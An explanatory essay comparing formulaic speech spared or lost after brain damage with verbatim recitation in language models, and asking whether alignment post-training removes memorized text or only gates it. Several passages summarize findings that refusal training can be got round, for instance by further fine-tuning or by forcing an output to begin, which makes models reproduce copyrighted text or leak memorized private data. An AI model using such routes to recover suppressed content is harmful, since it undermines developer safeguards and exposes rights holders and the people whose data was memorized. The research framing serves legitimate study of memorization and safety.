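# Whether memorized formulaic text in language models runs through pathways that alignment training leaves untouched

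## The question and the concepts it needs

Aphasia is a loss of language ability caused by brain damage, most often a stroke, and it rarely affects all of a person's speech equally. Some people with aphasia cannot name the digit 8 when they see it but can say "eight" when they count to ten. In *Developing and piloting a functional numeracy assessment for people with aphasia* (2025), a podcast from the Royal College of Speech and Language Therapists, Caroline Newton, a clinical linguist at University College London, describes people who work around this by counting up from one until they reach the word they want. Lum and Ellis (1999), in *Why do some aphasics show an advantage on some tests of nonpropositional (automatic) speech?*, found the same advantage for counting across a group of 16 patients.

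A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also memorizes text. Given the opening of a famous novel or a standard software licence, it can often continue word for word. Before release, developers train the model further, teaching it, among other things, what to decline. The first question is whether memorized text runs through its own machinery, as counting seems to in some patients. The second is whether the later training leaves that machinery unchanged. Answering one does not answer the other. Memorized text could have its own machinery that the later training still changes, or it could share all its machinery with ordinary text and still come through the training intact. The evidence from patients bears only on the first question.

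### Propositional speech and dissociations

Neurologists have divided speech along roughly this line since John Hughlings Jackson wrote about aphasia in the 1870s. In propositional speech, the speaker puts words together to express a particular thought, as in "I walked back to the house". What Jackson called automatic speech comes ready-made. *Switching Language Modes* (Sidtis, Van Lancker Sidtis and colleagues, 2018) repeats his examples, which include "take care", "goodbye" and "bless my life". Naming a digit is propositional even though the answer is a single word, because the speaker has to find that word without a run of preceding words to prompt it.

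A lesion is damage to brain tissue or, in a model, the deliberate disabling of some of its parts. When a lesion harms one ability and spares another, neuropsychologists call this a single dissociation. Damasceno (2010), in *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders*, asks for very poor performance on one task and normal or far better performance on the other.

Two abilities may share the same machinery even when damage removes only one of them, because one task may just be easier. Suppose that counting and naming both draw on a single system with 100 units of capacity, and that counting needs 30 of them and naming 70. A lesion that leaves 50 units abolishes naming and spares counting, even though no part of the system belongs to either ability alone. *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology* (Glymour, 1994) credits the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice with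 making this argument about neural networks. In 1930 Karl Lashley reported a real case in rats. Damage to more than 15 per cent of the cortex, wherever it occurred, seriously disturbed a rat's habit of running a complex maze, while the habit of running a simpler maze survived the loss of as much as half. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) uses the experiment to show how one region can serve two abilities and still appear to lose only the harder one when damaged.

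The worry applies fairly strongly to counting, because each number cues the next and most adults have said the sequence thousands of times. Someone naming an 8 that comes after a 3 doesn't have that help.

In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a stricter test, the double dissociation. It requires two patients with lesions in different places, one who can do task I but not task II and another who shows the reverse. In the example with 100 units, no lesion could produce the second patient, because any loss large enough to stop counting would also stop naming. Newton describes people who can no longer count in order and say "one, three, eight, ten". If one of them could still name single digits on sight, that person would be the second patient.

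Teuber thought that conclusive proof required a double dissociation, which may suggest that one suffices. It doesn't, and Davies treats the step from a double dissociation to separate modules as an inference to the best explanation, which a better explanation can overturn. Two objections matter for work on models. Juola and Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000), built a neural network with a single route for everything and still found apparent double dissociations in it. They put these down to the tails of a bell curve: with enough variation in performance, a few cases will look lopsided in each direction. That is a real hazard with language models, because a program can damage a network in ten thousand ways and an experimenter can then pick out the extremes. (The experimenter can also plot all ten thousand, which nobody can do with stroke patients.)

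Chater's *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* raises a different problem. Suppose two tasks use almost all the same mechanisms, but each has one small part to itself. Damage to those parts will produce a perfect double dissociation, so a task with "machinery of its own" may have very little of it.

### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Under greedy decoding it always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same output.

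The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how the model turns text into scores. Most of them are in two kinds of component that alternate through a stack of layers. An attention head copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms the information at each position separately, and can work like a lookup table that maps a certain combination of features to a certain continuation. Either could plausibly hold a memorized passage. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) reports that earlier attempts to locate such passages gave mixed results, with one study finding them in MLP layers and another in an attention head.

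Pretraining sets the model's initial learned weights. The model predicts each next token in a very large text corpus, and after each batch the training program adjusts every weight slightly so that the tokens that actually came next would have scored higher. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. All later training is called post-training. It includes supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on judgements about which of two answers is better, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that meet some criterion.

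Alignment training is the part of post-training meant to make a model helpful, honest and safe, and it includes teaching the model what to decline. Developers tend to mix it with the rest of post-training, so comparing a base model with its released version measures the effect of post-training as a whole. Attributing a change to alignment training requires a finer comparison.

### What counts as recitation

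Recitation is the word-for-word reproduction of a passage from the training data. To test for it, researchers give the model the first k tokens of a 2k-token training passage and check whether greedy decoding produces the remaining k exactly. That means the true next token must have the highest probability at each of those k positions, given all the true tokens before it.

Huang and colleagues, for example, count a sequence as memorized when the model correctly reproduces 32 tokens from a prefix of at most 32 tokens. They also use a graded measure, in which they prompt the model with stretches of 8, 16, 32 and 64 tokens from anywhere in the passage, let it continue for 64 tokens, and record the longest exact match from the start of a continuation. They exclude any prompt that already contains the first eight tokens of the continuation, since the model could copy them from the prompt.

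The test measures only behaviour, so it also counts text that people would not ordinarily call memorized. Huang and colleagues examined a model with 6.9 billion weights from the openly available Pythia family and found that 94% of the sequences it recited had occurred at least once in every five million training examples. They sorted the rarer ones by hand. Just over half were templates whose changeable parts were usually already in the prompt. Another 21% were variants of other texts, with differences in, for example, spacing or punctuation, and 8% combined common patterns. The remaining 17% followed an obvious pattern, such as repetition or numbers in order. Copies of the model saved before some of these rare sequences appeared in training could already produce them.

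Counting from one to ten is a standard example of rote speech in aphasia, but it is an awkward case for comparing patients with language models. A model may produce the same string through a general ability to continue a numbered list, which is closer to applying a rule than to reciting.

### Three kinds of memorized formula

People use "memorized" or "formulaic" for at least three sorts of text. One is the overlearned sequence, which a person has repeated until they can recite it by rote, such as the numbers, the weekdays, the alphabet or a prayer. Counting and the days of the week were the early examples of automatic speech, and Van Lancker Sidtis and Sidtis (2018), in *The Affective Nature of Formulaic Language*, describe how the category later grew to include many more phrases. Aphasia does not always affect even these early examples in the same way. Rath, Domahs and colleagues (2015),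 in *Patterns of linguistic and numerical performance in aphasia*, cite patients who could say which number comes next but not which day or month, and found no report of the opposite.

Researchers usually use "formulaic expressions" to mean conversational formulas and idioms, familiar fixed phrases that speakers know as units, like "how are you" or "out on a limb". Their meaning often does not follow from the words. Sidtis and colleagues had two trained native speakers identify such phrases by recognition, then check their form and social use. Use can matter more than wording. *Formulaic Language Resources May Help Overcome Difficulties in Speech-Motor Planning after Stroke* (2020) describes patients who get the opening consonant of "cool" wrong when the word has its literal meaning but right when it is a reply in conversation. A test that compares strings of tokens would miss that difference.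 Most such phrases are also far too short for a recitation test with a 32-token prefix.

Studies of memorization in language models usually use long passages, such as licences, news articles and the first page of *Harry Potter*. Some of these appear in the training data thousands of times and others only a few times, but one appearance is probably not enough for a model to memorize a passage. Huang and colleagues inserted new passages into Pythia's training data once each. With 128 passages per batch, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce at most about 12 tokens in a row, or about 5 when the researchers had first shuffled the tokens. Memorization was weaker with larger batches, and Pythia's actual pretraining used batches of 1,024.

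The two literatures mostly test different things. Studies of patients use sequences and short phrases, while studies of models use long passages. *Evaluation of reliability and validity of the Serbian Aphasia Screening Test* (2024) tests automatic speech by having patients count to 21 and list the weekdays, and patients can still get the point if the examiner supplies the first item. Huang and colleagues explicitly distinguish fixed expressions from the memorization they study in models. A finding about how patients say "good morning" after a stroke therefore does not carry over to a model's recital of a software licence.

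Van Lancker Sidtis and Sidtis attribute part of human formulaic speech to brain structures that store overlearned movements, but a language model has no movements to store. Prayers, pledges and nursery rhymes would be the fairest texts for testing both people and models, because both know them verbatim and the texts are long enough to measure.

### What "untouched" can mean

The claim that post-training leaves memorized text untouched is also ambiguous. It can mean that the weights holding a passage keep their values, that the mechanism stays the same (the model still produces the passage through the same heads and layers, even if some weights have changed), or only that the same prefix still elicits the passage. Researchers try to capture such a mechanism as a circuit, the smallest set of connected components that they find sufficient for a given behaviour. They can check the weights by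 comparing the model files from before and after post-training, and the output by prompting both models, but checking the mechanism requires experiments inside both.

A model's output can change even if the weights that store a memorized text do not. Suppose someone asks a base model to continue "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley, of number four, Privet". The weights that store the novel give "Drive" a score of 6, and the nearest rival, "I", which could begin a refusal, has a score of 2. If these are the only two candidates, "Drive" has a probability of 98%. Post-training then adjusts other weights that respond to requests for copyrighted text, and these add 5 to the score of "I". The weights that store the novel still give "Drive" a 6, but "I" now has 7, so the probability of "Drive" falls to 27% and greedy decoding picks "I" instead of continuing the recitation. Without the added 5, the model would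 recite the line again.

The reverse can also happen. If post-training had weakened the stored weights so that "Drive" scored 3 against an unchanged 2, its probability would have dropped from 98% to 73%. Greedy decoding would still pick it, so a recitation test would show no change.

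## Three answers and what each predicts

Memorized text may run through its own pathway, which post-training leaves unchanged. It may use the same pathways as ordinary text and change along with it. Or it may stay in the weights while post-training changes whether the model produces it, as in the Privet Drive example. No author appears to have made the whole comparison, from aphasia to alignment training, so each view below combines claims from different researchers, who have not necessarily endorsed the combination.

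Researchers have compared language models with people who have aphasia, but mostly on abilities other than producing formulaic text. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) compares the picture-naming errors of 88 patients with those of a model with noise added to its weights. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes disabling attention heads until a model's version of Cinderella resembled aphasic speech. *A similarity between language models and aphasia points to diagnoses for both* (2025), an article from the University of Tokyo's IRCN research centre, likens chatbots' fluent but false answers to a form of aphasia in which people speak easily but make little sense.

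The study closest to the full comparison is about pictures. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine film posters from memory and, separately, to describe them in words. The drawings failed about 6% of the items on a checklist, and the descriptions failed 45%. The team then trained a smaller model, Janus-Pro, to draw feet when asked for "secondary balance units", and later to refuse requests for pictures of feet. On average it refused 89% of requests that named feet but only 24% of those that used "secondary balance units". It could still draw feet when the experimenters forced it to begin an image.

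That is a dissociation, and it involves a kind of alignment training that leaves an ability in place. But the dissociation is between images and words rather than between stock phrases and new sentences. The 24% may also have arisen only because the refusals didn't generalize to a phrase that wasn't in the refusal training.

### Separate and spared

1. People store familiar phrases as units and produce them by a different route from new sentences.
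2. A language model likewise recites with machinery that does little for other text.
3. Post-training mostly changes the machinery that composes new answers.
4. Recitation therefore comes through post-training more or less unchanged.

Van Lancker Sidtis defends the claim about people, known as the dual-process account, in *What neurological disorders reveal about dual processing of language*. This account makes the claim about models more plausible by analogy, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If models have a separate route for formulaic text and post-training leaves it unchanged, recitation survives regardless of how people produce speech.

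The best-known support for the separate route in models comes from Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025). In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, they removed most recitation by editing a model's weights, while its logical reasoning held up. They still suspect that memorized text is spread widely through the model, so it could have its own machinery without that machinery being in one particular place.

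Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024; not the Huang who studied Pythia) come closest to holding both premises about models in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*. They trained models to add four numbers but to output an arbitrary code whenever the last two were a certain pair, such as 91 and 497. Some neurons behaved differently depending on whether the model gave the code or the sum. By shifting those neurons, they switched GPT-2 from the code to the sum in 70% of cases and from the sum to the code in 68%. They compare this specialization to how the brain's cortex divides its functions.

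They also conclude that the difference originates in the pretrained model and persists through fine-tuning. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because they froze the weights of a pretrained Llama model and trained only a small add-on, so fine-tuning could not change the original weights. A code for 91 + 497 is also very different from a page of *Harry Potter*, so the finding may not extend to memorized text.

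A better argument that post-training misses the separate route comes from the way training updates weights. In its simplest form, the update to a single weight is

change in weight = −η × a × g

where a is the signal that reaches the weight, g is how fast the prediction error rises as the weight's output rises, and η is a small step size. Suppose a neuron responds only to a software licence. While the model trains on an answer about baking, the neuron is silent, a is zero, and the weights that lead out of it don't move. (Some training programs also shrink every weight slightly at each step, whatever the example.) If most post-training examples are newly written answers, machinery that works only during recitation should receive very few updates.

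The argument fails when post-training includes requests for memorized text. Training a model not to print song lyrics may well activate whatever stores the lyrics, and then a is no longer zero. So even on this view, post-training is most likely to affect the passages that developers most want to suppress.

### Shared machinery

1. A model predicts every token with features it learned from ordinary text.
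2. A memorized passage is very familiar input, for which those features make one continuation far likelier than any other.
3. Recitation therefore has little or no machinery of its own.
4. Post-training changes the machinery that the model uses for ordinary text.
5. Recitation therefore changes too.

Huang and colleagues, studying Pythia, describe recitation as partly "language model decoding as usual" and contrast this with the hypothesis of dedicated weights. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, reach a similar position but find that the answer depends on the text. They trained models on simple stories, repeating 100 of them 128 times, and in a separate setting attached random strings of tokens to the repeated stories. They then tried to remove the memorized text by switching off the neurons responsible. One method was highly effective on the random strings but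 struggled with the natural stories, and removing the stories damaged the models' general performance more than removing the strings did.

They attribute the difference to entanglement, meaning that the model memorizes natural text with the same components it uses for language in general. They also prove, for a simplified network and under some assumptions, that gradient descent doesn't reach the solution that keeps memorization separate from general language use. A random password would then be a poor guide to how a model stores a prayer or a novel.

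If current models process memorized and other text with shared machinery, developers could apparently avoid this by training them differently. Ghosal and colleagues designed a training method that reserves a set of neurons for each repeated sequence and switches them off for the others. Disabling the reserved neurons after training closed more than half of the gap in prediction error between repeated and unseen text, and the model predicted new text as well as one with standard training.

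*Reason to Rote* (2025) reports an arrangement between separate and shared pathways. In models that learned a reasoning task while also memorizing some noisy answers, the circuit for generalizing appeared to be a subset of the circuit for memorizing. If recitation works this way, damage to the shared part would stop both recitation and new sentences, while damage to the rest of the memorizing circuit would stop only recitation. No damage could stop new sentences and spare recitation, the pattern of interest in aphasia, unless recitation needs less of the shared part. A nested arrangement would therefore fit the successful removal of recitation from a model but would be a poor match for the aphasia patients.

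The weak point of the shared-machinery argument is its last step, because sharing implies that post-training changes recitation somewhat, but not by how much. An exact recitation test can exaggerate small changes. If post-training alters the model's top choice at one position in a hundred, readers of ordinary prose would hardly notice, but a 50-token passage would survive intact only about 60% of the time (0.99^50), assuming the alterations are independent. However, memorized tokens usually have much higher probability than the alternatives, so the model's top choice should change less often for them than for ordinary tokens. A modest rise or fall in recitation is therefore hard to count for or against this view unless someone also measures how much the model's ordinary predictions have changed.

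### Stored but gated

1. Pretraining leaves some passages in the weights.
2. Post-training mostly adjusts how strongly existing components act, and seldom overwrites what they hold.
3. Those adjustments can stop the model from producing a passage.
4. A released model may therefore fail to recite a passage that it still holds, and a further adjustment can bring the passage back.

Here, "the store" means the weights that hold a passage, and "the gate" means the mechanism that determines whether the model produces it. In the Privet Drive example, the weights that favoured "Drive" were the store, and those that favoured "I" closed the gate.

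In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) found largely the same attention heads at work before and after post-training when a prompt contradicted a fact the model had learned. This supports the idea that post-training adjusts existing components, but they studied conflicts between facts, so applying the result to recitation requires an extra assumption. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found that further training on one novelist's books led models to reproduce books by others, and they concluded that alignment "hides memorization rather than removing it".

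The gate view can explain both recitation and its absence, since the gate can be open or closed. It becomes testable only when someone recovers a passage without including the missing text in the prompt or the further training. The test also needs a second model that never saw the passage and can't produce it after the same treatment. Without that comparison, some of the recovered words could be ones that any competent model would have guessed.

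The gating view is also compatible with either account of storage, since a gated passage could sit in machinery of its own or in weights that serve all kinds of text. Another possibility, which has no obvious advocate, is that recitation has its own machinery and post-training degrades it, perhaps because developers train models specifically not to recite copyrighted passages.

### Where the predictions differ

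The table lists what each view predicts for five kinds of observation. The last column marks where two views predict the same thing.

| Observation | Separate and spared | Shared machinery | Stored but gated | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers edit the weights to remove recitation | Other abilities survive, and the passage is gone | Other abilities suffer too | Other abilities survive if the edit only closes the gate, and the passage is recoverable | Separate and gated, on other abilities |
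| Researchers damage the model's ability to compose new text | Recitation survives, even when the damage is severe | Recitation may outlast composition at first, but fails as damage grows | No prediction without an account of the store | Separate and shared, when damage is mild |
| Researchers compare the weights before and after post-training | Weights behind recitation hardly change | Weights behind recitation change along with the rest | The store hardly changes, but the gate does | Separate and gated, on the weights that hold the passage |
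| Researchers measure recitation before and after post-training | About the same | Changes in step with ordinary text prediction | Can fall sharply, especially for text the model learned to decline | Shared and gated, if recitation falls |
| Researchers train the released model further on unrelated text | Little change | Usually falls, as new learning alters shared weights | Can return, if the training opens the gate | Shared and gated, if the new text also revives general abilities from pretraining |

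Damage that impairs composition is the closest parallel to aphasia. As in the 100-unit example, a model that can no longer compose sensible paragraphs but still recites a licence may have lost only the harder task. To support a separate route, an experimenter would have to increase the damage and find that recitation continues well after the model fails to compose even very easy new sentences. If the model instead lost recitation and kept composition, that would not rule out the nested circuits in *Reason to Rote*.

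An edit that stops a model from reciting a passage may have destroyed a separate store or only closed a gate, so the loss of recitation is not a clean test of separate against shared machinery. If different prompts or further training on other text bring the passage back, the edit left the store in place. Post-training that only added a gate would also leave the store in place, so finding that post-training hardly changed the weights behind a passage would count against the shared view but be consistent with the other two.

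A sharp fall in recitation after post-training would count against the simple version of "separate and spared". Continued recitation would be much less informative. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, cites evidence that text memorized during fine-tuning often persists after reinforcement learning from human feedback. A separate route could explain this, but so could shared weights that the reinforcement learning barely changed, or a gate that the model was never trained to close.

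Further training on unrelated text is the only row in which all three views predict different outcomes, and the published results are mixed too. Ghosal and colleagues describe a cycle during ordinary training in which a model learns a repeated sequence when it appears and partly forgets it while learning others, as the shared view would predict. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for correct answers to harmless factual questions instead made it reveal more memorized personal data, with no loss in reasoning.

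These results don't necessarily conflict, because the models started in different states. A model in the middle of pretraining has no refusals to undo, so further training can only strengthen or weaken the text it has stored, whereas a released model may still store passages that a gate keeps it from reciting. But the return of memorized text doesn't prove there was a gate, because rewarding factual answers could strengthen recall in general, which on the shared view would also improve recitation. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter could track the model's predictions on ordinary text from the same sources as the memorized passages. If recitation returned while those predictions stayed the same, the result would be hard to explain on the shared view.

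## What brain damage shows about formulaic speech

In 1861 the surgeon Paul Broca examined a man named Leborgne, who for some twenty years had answered nearly every question with the syllable "tan". When people failed to understand him he grew angry, and then he could swear "Sacré nom de Dieu". Leborgne died a few days later, and Broca found damage to his left frontal lobe. Gainotti (2021), in *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language*, credits this discovery with much of the later thinking about how the brain's two halves divide their work. The poet Charles Baudelaire had a left-hemisphere stroke at 45 and could then say only "Cré nom", a clipped form of the same oath.

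Diana Van Lancker Sidtis tells Baudelaire's story in a chapter of *Formulaic Language* (Corrigan, Moravcsik and colleagues, 2009). She became interested in formulaic phrases while watching speech therapy in Los Angeles, where patients who could not talk normally still produced certain phrases fluently and with normal intonation. Therapists in Britain and Germany later listed what their most severely affected patients could still say. Both lists contained swear words, names, numbers, formulas such as "all right" and sentence openings such as "I want to". A later analysis of Chinese patients found some of the same types.

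According to MedLink, an online neurology reference, Hughlings Jackson focused on the abilities that people with aphasia kept rather than the ones they lost. In 1874 he assigned propositional speech to the left hemisphere and automatic speech to the right. One argument for this division is that automatic phrases can survive damage to very different parts of the left hemisphere. The patients who kept these phrases are unlikely to have all kept the same patch of left-hemisphere tissue, but nearly all of them had an intact right hemisphere.

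Van Lancker Sidtis's dual-process account is a modern version of Jackson's idea. The left hemisphere builds new sentences from words and grammatical rules, while the right hemisphere and the basal ganglia together produce familiar phrases whole. The basal ganglia are clusters of cells deep in the brain that help to run well-practised movements. The two systems normally cooperate. For example, someone who says "I can't believe that ..." has a ready-made opening but must compose the rest.

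Some people can still say formulaic phrases after a left-hemisphere stroke, but this doesn't show which part of the brain produces them. *PET activation studies comparing two speech tasks widely used in surgical mapping* (Vanlancker-Sidtis, McIntosh and Grafton, 2003) lists undamaged parts of the left hemisphere, the right hemisphere and deeper structures as candidates, alone or in combination. It cites a study of left-hemisphere stroke patients whose mouths opened wider on the left side when they recited or sang. Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite side of the lower face, so the right hemisphere was probably controlling those movements, though the words could have come from another part of the brain.

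In one study, five patients and nine healthy people repeatedly counted to ten for 90 seconds and, separately, named as many animals as they could. The patients counted about as well as the healthy group but named significantly fewer animals. All five patients could already count better than they could find words when they entered the study, so the study can't show how common this pattern is. PET scans of the patients showed no pattern of brain activity specific to counting.

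### The same words in two tasks

Counting may survive simply because it is easy. Lum and Ellis addressed part of this problem by having patients produce the same items in an automatic and a propositional task. In an earlier study, from 1994, they had tested 28 patients on tasks such as counting, reciting the weekdays and repeating nursery rhymes, and only six showed a clear advantage for automatic speech. In 1999 they gave 16 patients these three pairs of tasks:

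| What the patient produced | Automatic version | Propositional version | Advantage for the automatic version, across the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The numbers 1 to 10 | Counting in order | Naming written digits out of order | Strong |
| The name of a picture, such as "bush" | After a familiar cue: "Don't beat around the ..." | After a new cue: "Don't dig behind the ..." | Strong |
| A whole phrase | Repeating a well-known phrase | Repeating a new phrase | Weaker |

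Only five patients showed the advantage on all three pairs. The other eleven showed it on one or two, and Lum and Ellis found that no patient did better on the propositional version of any task.

A single system with limited capacity could produce nearly all of this. In the earlier example, counting needed 30 units of capacity and naming digits needed 70, so no patient could name digits but not count, and a patient with 80 units left could do both. Other pairs of tasks would have different thresholds. If naming a picture takes 45 units after a familiar cue and 85 after a new one, the patient with 80 units could name it only after the familiar cue, and so would show an advantage for familiar material with pictures but not with numbers. Differences between patients therefore don't require separate routes.

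If one patient had an advantage only for numbers, another only for pictures and a third only for phrases, a single capacity could not explain all three, unless the differences came from noise in the tests. Under a single-capacity explanation, each pair of tasks has a range of remaining capacity in which a patient passes the automatic version and fails the other. Five patients had all three advantages, so the three ranges must overlap. At least one range must then be completely covered by the other two, and no patient could have that advantage alone. Lum and Ellis did find that the patients' patterns were related to their scores on other language and cognitive tests, which may mean that the advantage has several causes.

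Familiar and new phrases matched for their words still differ in how much they help a patient find those words. "Don't beat around the" leaves little room for any word but "bush", and "seven" prompts "eight". The advantage for familiar phrases was weakest in the repetition tasks, where patients heard every word of both kinds of phrase. This fits the idea that much of the advantage comes from the prompt, although repetition may also have been easy enough to hide a difference.

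The dual-process account predicts that some patients with damage to the right hemisphere or the basal ganglia can compose sentences but can't count. Neither an easier task nor a better prompt would explain this pattern.

### Fewer formulas after right-hemisphere damage

In 2006 Van Lancker Sidtis and Whitney Postman compared transcripts of people with left-hemisphere damage, people with right-hemisphere damage and healthy people talking about subjects like family and work. They counted the words in formulaic expressions across nine categories, including idioms, swear words, numerals, familiar names and pause fillers such as "uh". Formulaic words made up 25% of the total for healthy speakers, 30% after left-hemisphere damage and 17% after right-hemisphere damage. Both patient groups differed significantly from the healthy speakers.

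The rise in the formulaic share of speech after left-hemisphere damage is weak evidence for a separate route, because it could come entirely from a loss of other words. Suppose a healthy speaker produces 250 formulaic words and 750 others. If a stroke removes 167 of the other words but no formulaic ones, the formulaic share rises from 25% to 30%. A single system that loses its harder tasks first would produce the same rise.

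The fall after right-hemisphere damage is more informative. If the speaker still produces 750 other words, a share of 17% means about 154 formulaic words, down nearly 40% from 250. A general loss of capacity should not remove the easier material first. But the share could also fall because the patient talks more. If the number of other words rose to about 1,220, the same 250 formulaic words would make up 17%. Shares alone can't distinguish these possibilities, but word counts for equal stretches of time would help.

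Van Lancker Sidtis warns that the study had too few people and too few expressions to draw firm conclusions about the nine categories. For example, the right-hemisphere group used almost no pause fillers, but the transcribers may have left out some of the "ums" and "uhs", and the recordings were no longer available to check. If the transcribers left out more for that group, some of the difference between 25% and 17% is due to transcription error.

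She then studied three patients from audio and video recordings. Heine, Kuteva and Kaltenböck (2014), in *Discourse Grammar, the dual process model, and brain lateralization*, give the results:

- A man with a large right-hemisphere lesion had a formulaic share of 11%.
- A woman with damage below the cortex on the right side had 16.9%. She complained that she no longer produced the "little words" of conversation, and she had difficulty with greetings and goodbyes.
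- A patient with left-hemisphere damage, who spoke fluently, had 51.9%.
- Healthy speakers had 20.1%.

The result is in the same direction as the earlier study's, and this time the researchers had recordings they could check. But healthy speakers scored 25% in one study and 20.1% in the other, a difference about as large as the 2006 difference between healthy people and those with left-hemisphere damage.

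Definitions create much larger differences. Van Lancker Sidtis estimates that between a quarter and a half of normal conversation is formulaic, depending on the categories counted. *Comparing patterns of familiar language use across spontaneous speech contexts* (Torrington Eaton and Burrowes, 2021) cites estimates from 20% to 75% for typical English speakers. Comparing a patient in one study with healthy speakers in another therefore makes little sense unless both studies used the same categories.

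Later work supports the fall in formulaic speech after right-hemisphere damage somewhat better than the rise after left-hemisphere damage. Torrington Eaton, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *How about that*, summarize several studies as finding that the share of formulaic speech was similar to normal or higher after left-hemisphere damage, and significantly lower after right-hemisphere damage. However, Van Lancker Sidtis and Sidtis describe the result for right-hemisphere patients in one of the cited studies as only a trend.

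### The man who could no longer pray or count

The clearest case of lost automatic speech is a right-handed man of 75 who had a stroke in the right basal ganglia. *Disruption of Automatic Speech Following a Right Basal Ganglia Lesion* (Speedie, 1993) reports that he could no longer recite familiar verses and that his counting, singing, rhymes and swearing were impaired. His speech also no longer contained overused phrases. He could still put his own thoughts into words in both French and Hebrew, and he understood the automatic speech that he had trouble producing. Vanlancker-Sidtis and colleagues add that the verses were well-known prayers and that the counting was from 1 to 20.

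Many patients with left-hemisphere damage can count but struggle to say anything new. This man showed the opposite pattern, which completes a double dissociation. If both abilities relied on a single capacity, anyone who can still converse in two languages should find it easy to count to 20.

The double dissociation falls short of Teuber's ideal because different researchers gave the two kinds of patient different tests. It also depends heavily on one man whose automatic speech was impaired. In 2003, Vanlancker-Sidtis and colleagues knew of no other study of such an impairment, although clinicians had been describing preserved automatic speech for well over a century. Because his case is so rare, it could be one of the lopsided cases that Juola and Plunkett expect from chance variation. But the impairment could be more common than it appears from published cases, since doctors may have little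 reason to ask a patient who talks normally to recite a prayer.

The man could still use idioms and social greetings, which is hard to explain under the dual-process account. That account classes them as formulas, along with prayers and counting. If a single circuit through the basal ganglia produces all of these, damage there should have put all of them at risk.

Perhaps the damaged region matters mainly for long sequences. Prayers, songs, rhymes and numbers require a speaker to keep going in the right order, whereas a greeting takes only a word or two and an idiom can be part of a sentence the speaker is composing. Swearing doesn't fit this explanation, since most curses are shorter than most idioms. But swearing is strongly emotional, so the man may have had more than one problem.

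The woman with damage below the cortex on the right side had trouble with greetings, which the man could still produce. The two lesions may have been in different places, and the two studies elicited speech differently. Still, formulaic speech looks more like several abilities that a stroke can impair separately than like a single ability. What language models recite is closer to the prayers and verses that the man lost than to the greetings he kept.

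Heine and colleagues describe a comprehension test on which people with left-hemisphere damage understood idioms and formulas better than literal sentences, while people with right-hemisphere damage showed the opposite pattern. This double dissociation is between groups, so it does not depend on a single patient. But the man with the basal ganglia lesion still understood the phrases he could not say, so producing a formula may use different machinery from recognizing one. The test is therefore weaker evidence for a separate route for speaking.

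### Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease

Degenerative diseases provide evidence that doesn't depend on strokes. Alzheimer's disease leaves the basal ganglia largely intact for a long time, while Parkinson's disease impairs motor structures below the cortex. Van Lancker Sidtis and Sidtis report that people with Alzheimer's use a higher proportion of formulaic expressions than healthy speakers, and people with Parkinson's use a lower one. They take this as support for the role of the basal ganglia in formulaic speech.

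The rise in formulaic speech in Alzheimer's, like the rise after left-hemisphere strokes, may only mean that patients have lost the ability to find words for new thoughts, so formulas make up more of what remains. The fall in Parkinson's is harder to explain this way, since a general decline in language should make people rely more on stock phrases. The fall also extends the evidence for lost formulas beyond people with right-hemisphere strokes.

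However, this contrast doesn't show that the basal ganglia explain the difference. *Reorganization of the Neurobiology of Language After Sentence Overlearning* suggests that it may instead come from the sensorimotor regions, which control movement and process sensation and which Alzheimer's disease preserves. Either explanation allows well-practised speech to survive the loss of other language, but only the basal ganglia explanation supports the dual-process account's claim about that region.

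### Which phrases patients still use

Larger studies of aphasia suggest that patients keep some familiar phrases much better than others. Torrington Eaton and Burrowes compared 77 people with Broca's aphasia, whose speech is halting and has reduced grammar, with 77 healthy people of the same age and gender. Participants told the story of Cinderella and talked about three other topics. The patients used a significantly higher proportion of stereotyped expressions tied to a situation, like "sure thing!", than the healthy participants. The two groups did not differ significantly in their use of lexical bundles, which are neutral connecting phrases like "in order to".

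Lexical bundles are familiar strings too, so familiarity alone doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps bundles are harder because they usually need new words around them. Someone who says "in order to" has to say what comes next, while "sure thing!" is complete on its own. The dual-process account can explain this if its separate route mainly produces complete utterances, but a single damaged system would also do better with utterances that need no further composition.

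The patients' use of familiar phrases also varied with the topic and the severity of their aphasia, while the healthy speakers' use varied little. The share of a patient's speech that is formulaic therefore depends partly on what the interviewer asks.

Torrington Eaton and colleagues extended the comparison to other kinds of aphasia, using recordings of 219 people from a shared archive (the abstract gives the number as 144). They scored each phrase on features such as its frequency in spoken American English, its length and whether it could stand alone. People with nonfluent aphasia used phrases that were shorter, more common and more often complete. A statistical model combined several of these scores with whether the person had been diagnosed with apraxia of speech, a difficulty in planning speech movements. It correctly classified 88.4% of people with fluent aphasia and 70.3% of those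 with nonfluent aphasia.

The scoring counted single words such as "okay" and "yeah" as formulaic. In one participant's results, "yeah" had a frequency of 161,230 in the reference corpus, compared with 152 for "long story short". Someone who says little beyond "yeah" would automatically score high on frequency and completeness and low on length. So the three findings may largely reflect the reliance of people with nonfluent aphasia on very short replies.

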